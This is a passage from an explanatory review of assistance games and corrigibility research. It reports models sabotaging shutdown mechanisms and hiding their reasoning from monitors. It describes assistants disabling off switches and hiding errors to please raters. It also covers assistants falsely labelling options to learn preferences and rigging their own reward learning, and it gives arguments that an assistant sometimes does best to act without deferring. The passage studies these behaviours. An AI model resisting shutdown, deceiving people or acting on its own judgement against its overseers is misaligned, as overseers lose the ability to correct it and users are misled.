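| 1% | 3.43 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| 0% | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 | 0% |

As the assistant becomes certain that the plan is good, the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero. An assistant with no doubt left is indifferent between waiting and acting if the person never errs, and prefers to act if the person might err. Waiting must also take little or none of the person's time. If it took up 0.1 worth of that time, as a question does in the tea example, an assistant with a 1% doubt would act without asking.

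For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope. E[π′(U)] therefore measures how closely the person's choices follow the value of the plan. C is the event that the person overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is the loss these interventions would cause if they were random. The assistant waits when its uncertainty, multiplied by the person's reliability, is greater than that loss.

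An assistant should not always wait for a person's approval. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about its task, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Designers also cannot guarantee deference by making an assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations, an assistant with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

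A wider form of the same trade-off appears when people give a machine orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or not. The person in the tea example likes tea but picks the wrong drink 27% of the time, so an obedient assistant serves the wrong drink just as often. An assistant that has learned from many earlier choices that the person likes tea can ignore the occasional order for coffee. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes, and that in the long run the people who make the most mistakes gain the most from disobedience. But the proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person, so for now they wanted robots to err on the side of obedience.

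An assistant may also mistake indecision for error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who can't rank two options because they are good in different ways. Raters usually can't express this in the training data for chatbots, because they have to pick one answer. They may pick differently on different days and so look unreliable. An assistant that saw only such random choices would infer an error rate of 50%, well above the 36% at which it stops waiting in the first row of the table. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants need a way to represent incomplete preferences, in which neither option is better but the two aren't equal.

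In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues have the person first reveal some preferences. The assistant learns a model of the person's values from them, then decides whether to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had represented an irrational person as one who always picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their version uses a person with limited reasoning ability and leads to the same result. An assistant always defers to a fully rational person, but it can defer to anyone else only if it represents its own uncertainty. They conclude that a learned model of preferences that gives a single best estimate, as most neural networks do, may lead an assistant to disable its own off switch.

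### When the assistant's assumptions are wrong

Every calculation so far has used the assistant's own belief about U. If that belief wrongly rules out harm, the off switch can fail when people would want to use it. Suppose the assistant gives no probability to −4, but the plan really is worth −4. The person tries to stop it. Since the assistant considers only 1 and 6 possible, it attributes the attempt to human error. It expects 3.5 from acting and slightly less from waiting, so it acts, and the person loses 4.

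*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a series of counterexamples based on this kind of misspecification. In the main one, an assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the assistant believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

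| θ | True value of the risky option | Value according to the faulty assistant | Value of the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but the risky option looks better to it whatever θ is, so no order from the person can change its choice. That choice causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the expected value would be negative.

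A shutdown command that takes effect halfway through the risky option makes no difference if the assistant can choose whether to follow it, because shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to this one command, the person can order the safe option and shut down any assistant that disobeys. This arrangement is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the assistant works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

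The repair fails if the assistant can avoid receiving the shutdown command. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then even a correctly programmed assistant shuts down immediately and does no work. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the command slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the command slightly raises it. Carey argued for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that keeps working when the rest of the program contains serious errors. He thought the assistance-game framework could probably describe such a system, so his criticism is of relying on uncertainty alone.

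Milli and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem in simulations where a person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than one that simply followed orders. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

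They also proposed a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one because its program gives both the same label. It would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action indefinitely.

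An assistant can also go wrong by giving the truth a low probability, as in the block-stacking task, where it is confident enough of the wrong shape to build it whatever the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* treats this as a failure of corrigibility, although the task has no off switch. It proposes an assistant that works out how a simpler assistant would interpret each move, how a person who anticipated this would act, and hence what the actual move means. In games where this reasoning links each goal to a different action, the person can obtain any goal on the assistant's list, however unlikely the assistant first thought it was, but cannot obtain a goal that is missing from the list.

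*Human Control* (2023) proves that the assistant in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant person would certainly request it. The proof assumes that the assistant can infer what only the person knew at first, controls its own shutdown, and knows what the person observes. It also assumes that the person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.

### Fully updated deference

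In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. An assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

In the running example, waiting is worth 1.97 when the error rate is 10%. Suppose the assistant can instead disable the switch, discover the true value of U while losing 0.1 of value, and go ahead only if the plan is good. This is worth 2.33 − 0.1 = 2.23, so the assistant prefers it. The assistant is as uncertain as before, but its uncertainty is now a reason to investigate rather than defer.

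Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made this point the basis of a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI system that considers three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer tries to switch it off. The system concludes that blue paperclips were wrong but can't tell which of the other theories is right. It now sees shutdown as a good option, because people left to themselves will pursue what they really want, and that is likely to overlap with the correct theory. But it would prefer to refuse to shut down, ask people for their favourite colour, and then make red paperclips for ever.

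Russell replied that the example assumes the disaster from the start, because a system can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave zero probability to everything else, including what people actually want. If the designers exclude the exact truth but include something 0.1% away from it, people would still receive at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also defended the original result, arguing that if the system plans to keep observing and this is guaranteed to be harmless, it is hard to see the objection. Without that guarantee, the system should ask permission to keep observing too.

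Yudkowsky answered that a system stops deferring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of collecting, which happens well before it is certain. A capable system can also predict this and protect itself from shutdown in advance. He expects that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would end up far from those values, and that the system would not let anyone edit the rule afterwards. Even with a perfect rule, people would never need to correct the system, but that would not mean they could correct it.

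According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men disagree about whether the system can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem doesn't settle this, since it assumes the assistant's belief is correct. If the truth is among the possibilities the assistant considers and the evidence points to it, the assistant stops deferring because it has learned what the person wants, and little is lost. It also stops deferring if the truth is missing from those possibilities, and nothing in its own calculations distinguishes the two cases.

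### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where each player sees only part of the situation. They found that the best joint strategy can still have the assistant bypass the person, even when the person is rational, the two share a reward and nothing is misspecified.

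In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

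| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average value is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the person says no. On version 2.0 the average value is 2, so the person says yes. Across the four equally likely cases, this strategy has an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

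The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then runs in both cases, for a total of 3 − 1 = 2. When the assistant asks about modern code, the person allows it on version 2.0, which adds 5, and refuses on version 1.0. This strategy is worth 7/4, more than any other. The assistant sometimes runs the wrong code without permission, but that loses only 1.

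Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. It would be natural to expect deference to increase steadily as the person learns more. A variant of the file example shows that it need not. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

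| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to always wait. The person then allows the code on 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, for an average of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and wait only with type B, which the person refuses on 1.0. The average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still always waited. With the extra detail, the code can run in every case except the disastrous one, but only if the person can infer from the request for permission that the code is type B.

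Deferring therefore serves as a message, and letting the players talk can restore deference, as it does in the first file example. If the assistant can say which type of code it has, the person can allow just the two good combinations, and always waiting is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant able to report everything it sees can always defer without loss. But when the assistant can send only a limited number of messages, adding one more can make an assistant that always waited almost never wait.

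The person benefits from the assistant's independence in all these games, so that independence is not obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that a model's payoffs rarely capture everything a person cares about, so a strategy that is best by those payoffs may still be undesirable. They leave open how often this happens outside constructed examples. The games also last for one round and let the person give feedback without reducing the payoff, which earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had found necessary for the original result.

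### Correction that does not depend on doubt

Since deference based on uncertainty can fail in so many ways, some researchers make correction part of the objective instead. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate goals in order of priority:

1. Defer to the person.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
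5. Do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these goals. The weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the first file example, the task reward lies between −5 and 5, so disobeying can gain at most 10. Suppose deference has a weight of 23 and the task a weight of 1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, a weighted difference of 46. So the assistant waits with both types of code, whatever either player knows and however unreliable the person is.

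Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to assistants that create copies of themselves, and proves that small errors in learning the five goals cause only a small probability of failure. The guarantee is strong because deference no longer depends on whether deferring is useful. For the same reason, the car would wait for the toddler. Nayebi also proves that a correctable assistant can make people worse off on average and that a beneficial one can resist correction. For an assistant to be both correctable and beneficial, the person must switch it off whenever that is expected to be better, and shutdown must not be harmful on average. The designers still have to teach the assistant what counts as deference or truth in unfamiliar situations, which Nayebi considers the main remaining difficulty.

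Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar ranking by a different argument. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is meant to take precedence. If obeying a shutdown command has a fixed value, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the command absolute priority, so that no success at the task can make up for ignoring it. Obedience has value only when the person has given the command, so the assistant has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

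Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch result assumes an assistant that is already trying to serve the person, and that building one is an unsolved problem. Hudson's method starts from almost any goal and removes the assistant's reason to protect it. The method first lets the assistant refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. For each action, the assistant then receives the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

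Suppose a robot is heading for a target, and the direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Taking the direct path and refusing any request is worth 10. Detouring to press a button that blocks requests is worth 9. Taking the direct path and accepting requests is worth 6, because the robot may be shut down before it arrives. Under the new rule, this last option is worth 10 plus the bonus, more than any alternative. The robot then has no reason to press the button. It also has no reason to seek shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not it receives one.

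The method worked in grid-world experiments. In a test with language models, instructions based on the same idea greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from detecting them and shutting them down. The theory still has a gap, because the rule discourages an assistant from blocking corrections only if blocking them leaves it at least slightly worse off. Designers have to make sure that it does.

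## Does an assistance game remove the reason to deceive?

A chatbot trained on human ratings can gain by giving raters a false impression, because its score depends on what they believe. Experiments support this. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what actually happens and what the person wants. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games remove incentives for deception, a stronger claim than Critch and Russell's view that they help to some degree. But in some assistance games, the best assistant hides information from the person or even gives them false information, although the person's preferences never change.

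### The payoff argument

The argument compares what the two kinds of training reward:

1. In RLHF, raters score an answer by what they believe about it. If a false statement makes a poor answer look good, the score rises, and training makes such statements more common.
2. In an assistance game, the shared reward doesn't depend on how good the outcome looks, so a false belief in the person's mind earns the assistant nothing by itself.
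3. Beliefs still matter indirectly, because people act on them. Someone who wrongly thinks that a program works may go on to use it, which lowers the shared reward. Their actions are also the assistant's evidence about θ, and a false belief can make that evidence misleading.

The second step, on which Laidlaw and colleagues mainly rely, can fail when people value a belief for its own sake. If someone wants reassurance, for example, a comforting lie could raise the reward. The third step describes only a tendency, because the definition of the game doesn't guarantee that people act better, or reveal more about themselves, when they know more.

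Russell gave a broader version in November 2026, in *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. According to ERR's summary, he said that chatbots flatter people because reinforcement learning trains them to please, so they give the answers people expect, even false ones. He again proposed a system that stays uncertain of its objective, but added that where it lacks knowledge, it should follow the interests of all humanity and not just those of one user. This condition goes beyond the two-player game, because an assistant that weighs everyone's interests no longer shares its user's reward. It might gain by misleading a user whose plans would harm others.

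### What raters reward

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of what the assistant does, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. Let J be a policy's true expected reward and J_obs its expected reward as the rater judges it. With unlimited data, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

The rater can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater's estimate is too high, counting cases where it isn't as zero. The underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which it is too low. It follows that J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the truly best one:

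- **Deceptive inflation:** the learned policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the learned policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

At least one of two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J, which equals E⁺ − E⁻, must grow. This means that E⁺ rises (deceptive inflation), E⁻ falls (overjustification), or both.

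In one example, an assistant has to install some software, and it can log errors as usual, hide them, or skip the job. A hidden failure and a skipped job both leave a blank log. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a blank log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure. With the illustrative values below, the rater values a blank log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

| Result | What the rater sees | True value | Rater's estimate |
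|---|---|---|---|
| Success | success message | 6 | 6 |
| Failure, error shown | error message | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, error hidden | blank log | −5 | −1 |
| Job skipped | blank log | 0 | −1 |

Logging errors has a true value of (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and the rater judges it correctly. Hiding errors has a true value of (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5, but the rater judges it to be (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Logging errors would score higher only if the rater were more than 80% sure that a blank log hid a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a small version of this task, the agents switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted. An assistant that received the true values would log its errors.

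Overjustification can arise when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose an installation always works and normally leaves a blank log. A success with a blank log is worth 6, while a success with a long, tedious log is worth 5. A rater who thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean that the assistant did nothing values it at 3. The long log then scores higher, although the person would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

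Neither failure requires an intention to deceive. Both would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because a rater who knew that the assistant hides errors would count a blank log as a failure. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

### Evidence from trained models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found the predicted gap between ratings and results. In *RLHS*, they trained language models to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The shopper, played by another language model, had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The simulated shopper compared conversations before learning whether the product was suitable. As training continued, satisfaction rose while true utility, which depended on suitability and price, fell below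 zero. In one example, the trained model claimed that two televisions met the 8K requirement when neither did.

The researchers then tested trained models with 200 people. Participants who used a model trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average just after deciding whether to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64%.

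*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but all four measured types of misleading language became more common in a shopping test. In a test of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% (unverified claims and true but misleading statements) to about 10% (weasel words). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data bias the learned reward, and therefore the model, towards uncritical agreement. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that training small models only on the visible results of a search task raised their use of a forbidden source of answers from under 1% to nearly 100%. However, similar training reduced deception in a role-playing test for two of the three models.

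Training on preferences doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies faking, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. A comparison of public models with and without preference training found no significant difference in how often they did this. Such faking also has little to do with pleasing a rater who can't see the outcome. The shopping experiments were designed so that a false claim would be rewarded, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it affects products in use.

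### When the best assistant hides something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Russell, tested the other half of the argument in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025). They asked whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever have a reason to limit what the person sees. In their games, either player may have only a partial view, but θ is fixed, as in the 2016 definition.

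An action counts as observation interference if the assistant could have done something else that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person more information. One signal is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first, for instance by crossing out part of it, but not the first from the second. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty.

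Their first example supports the payoff argument. The assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and it succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to interfere if it sees nothing that the person can't see and the person plays the best strategy.

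An assistant with private knowledge may need to interfere. In another example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list chooses a compatible version a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the person always chooses a compatible one.

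The shorter list contains information that the full list lacks. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell which ones are compatible. The example is therefore consistent with the rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions.

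Emmons and colleagues also proved that an assistant able to send unlimited messages never needs to interfere to pass on what it knows. It could show the full list and recommend a version. They still expect the problem to matter in practice for assistants that can write to the person, because people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

### A false label instead of a question

The clearest conflict with the payoff argument arises when the assistant needs information from the person. In one example, a person has to choose between two computers for a job. Some computers use graphics processors (GPUs) and others use ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. The person has a strong preference between GPUs and CPUs and a weak preference between AMD and Intel. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for the person.

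Today's two computers are of different makes but both use CPUs, so the assistant can't learn the person's stronger preference, between CPUs and GPUs, from an ordinary choice. It can learn this by falsely listing one of them as a GPU computer and seeing which one the person picks. Suppose the preferred make is worth 1 in today's job, and the preferred type is worth 10 in the later one. A person who believes the false label chooses by type and gets the preferred make only half the time, but the assistant then knows which type to choose for the later job.

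| What the players do | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, assistant guesses later | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One false label | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True labels, person uses today's choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True labels, person states the preference for free | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false label slightly lowers the value of today's choice but improves the assistant's evidence. With the best joint strategy, the players can do equally well without the false label. They could agree that choosing the first computer means "I prefer GPUs" and choosing the second means "I prefer CPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the person would have to ignore which of today's computers they actually prefer. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, since the person has the missing information. The incentive to deceive disappears if both players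 can communicate freely.

Stating a preference usually takes some of the person's time. If that time is worth more than 0.5, the false label gives a higher total than asking. A single question about a strong preference would usually be worth the time, but Emmons and colleagues are considering assistants that make many decisions and would be a nuisance if they asked about each one.

The payoffs in the table leave out any dislike of being misled. If a false label lowered the person's payoff by more than 4.5, the assistant would do better to guess, even if it couldn't ask. Many people care about honesty, and θ can include this. The assistant's honesty then depends on how much it thinks the person minds being misled, not on the shared reward alone.

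### Withholding details from people who make mistakes

Human error can also make it best to withhold information, even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues show this with a person who must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0. The better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can provide the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4.

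Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, like the tea drinker, so they make fewer mistakes when the options seem further apart. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7. The average result is (0.73 × 1 + 0.999 × 7)/2, or about 3.86. After reading the summary, they always see an expected gap of 4 and choose correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The assistant should therefore give them the summary.

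The advantage is small and depends on how error-prone the person is. With β = 0.1, the manual does better than the summary (about 2.60 versus about 2.39) because clear information about the high-stakes case matters more. An assistant that misjudges a person's reliability could therefore withhold details that would have helped. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes.

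They explored the balance between helping and hiding with an experiment on simulated shoppers. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person knows the first quality of every product, and the assistant knows the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person then chooses among the rest by applying the Boltzmann rule to the first quality alone. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting an unknown quality as 0.5.

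Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 rounds for each setting. The extreme cases also have exact solutions, which give these average values for the chosen product:

| Products hidden | Random chooser, assistant knows 2 qualities | Perfect chooser, assistant knows 2 qualities | Perfect chooser, assistant knows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
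| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

If the person chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products, which in effect makes the choice for them. If the person reliably picks the product that looks best, hiding one product helps, but hiding more makes too little use of what the person knows. But an assistant with no private knowledge should hide nothing from such a person. The simulations showed the same pattern, and assistants with more private knowledge had a reason to hide more products.

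Short summaries and filtered lists are ordinary forms of help that few people would call deceptive. The false label is different because it works only if the person believes something untrue. All these assistants act for the person's benefit, so Emmons and colleagues conclude that interference isn't always bad. They suggest that future systems could tell people when they withhold information and let people override that choice. Such a notice would suit the filtered list, but the false label would stop working if the person were told about it.

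### Could the person mislead the assistant?

The shared reward should also discourage the person from lying. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, in the versions of the game they studied, the person has no incentive to lie about their preferences. A lie would only steer the assistant towards options the person likes less.

This reasoning can fail when several people share an assistant, because each has their own reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that watches several people make choices and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Suppose two flatmates share an assistant that orders one dinner. The first values curry at 3 and pizza at 0, and the second values curry at 0 and pizza at 4. If both are honest, the assistant orders pizza. If the first flatmate behaves as though curry were worth 5, the assistant orders curry.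 That flatmate gains 3, but their actual combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

Fickinger and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, so strategic behaviour may make people's preferences harder to learn. But people in their model reveal their preferences through real choices, which discourages deception because misleading the assistant means choosing options they like less. If pretending lowered the first flatmate's payoff by more than 3, it wouldn't be worthwhile.

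### From the ideal payoff to a training signal

The payoff argument applies to an assistant that maximises the true reward, but a training program first has to calculate that reward. AssistanceZero could be trained on the true reward because the simulator had the blueprint of every house. No such blueprint exists for someone who wants medical advice or help with a difficult decision, so developers have to use a substitute, such as a rating or another model's judgement. If the assistant can influence that substitute without improving the outcome, training can reward deception again, even if the designers describe the task as an assistance game.

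One possible repair is to model what raters can see and account for this when learning from their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where standard RLHF had missed the best policy. The new method found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

Even with a perfect model of the rater, the assistant may not learn the correct reward function. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Feedback therefore can't show how much the person minds that setting when the installation succeeds, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding errors in that case can fit the data as well as the correct one. Lang and colleagues proved that when feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater cause only small errors in the learned reward.

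Another repair is to collect ratings after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the outcomes. The simulator can run without access to the conversation, so the assistant can't gain by using its claims to make the predictions more optimistic. The predictions may still be wrong.

In the study with 200 people, this change made little difference to first impressions but a large difference to results:

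| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Rating simulated outcomes brings the training signal closer to the ideal payoff, at least for simple purchases. Liang and colleagues expect decisions with long chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations. They could measure true utility because they gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that the chatbot could not change.

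## Why does uncertainty fail to protect people whose preferences can be changed?

Shoppers often change their minds about what they need while talking to an adviser, and an adviser who does better when customers are satisfied may prefer some changes to others. The standard assistance game leaves this out because it keeps the person's preferences, θ, fixed. An assistant that is unsure of θ can only try to learn it. If the assistant can also change θ, it may be exactly as uncertain as the theory recommends and still do better by changing the person than by serving them.

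### Why steering a sound belief gains nothing

In the tea drinker example, the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to the person preferring tea and 0.5 to their preferring coffee. Suppose that tea is easier to make. The assistant could ask a leading question: "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" Everyone who prefers tea says yes, and 60% of the people who prefer coffee also say yes out of politeness.

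The assistant now gets a "yes" 80% of the time. But it accounts for the question's effect on people, so by Bayes' rule a "yes" raises its belief in tea only to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A "no" lowers the belief to 0. The average belief after the answer is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before the question.

The same holds for any question or observation. If the assistant expected the evidence to raise its belief in tea, it should have raised that belief already. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The assistant's choice of questions can change how much it learns, but can't shift its belief in either direction on average.

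The leading question also makes the assistant worse at its job. After a neutral question that people answer truthfully, the assistant always serves the right drink. After the leading question, it is right only 70% of the time, because it serves tea to the coffee lovers who said "yes", who make up the other 30% of cases. An assistant may still have a reason to mislead someone when this produces better evidence, as the false computer label did, but it has no reason to favour an answer because it would be convenient.

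### Learning that the assistant can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this protection holds for a machine that learns its reward function while acting on it. In the paper's main example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and adopting the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can expect 1. How much control the child has over the goal depends on what each parent would say.

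| What the child knows | Kind of learning | What asking a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | Uninfluenceable | Reveals something already settled |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Leaves the odds at 50:50, but settles the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Lets the child pick a goal by picking a parent |

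A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that everything the machine observes is merely evidence about those facts. It is unriggable if the reward function the machine ends up with is the same on average whatever the machine does. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. A machine told to maximise the reward that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written, but if it is told to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself.

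Unriggable learning can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a machine plays in a game of chess. One reward function gives the machine 1 when white wins, and the other gives it 1 when black wins. By default the machine gets the function that matches its side, but before the toss it can swap the two. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the machine is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

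Riggable learning can lead a machine to act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both careers. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because he can then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 if he asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse under every possible reward function. For every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does choose such an option.

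They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each step lowered the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as the correct one:

- When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9, but the agent's rule for learning recognised an answer only after the agent had heard it.
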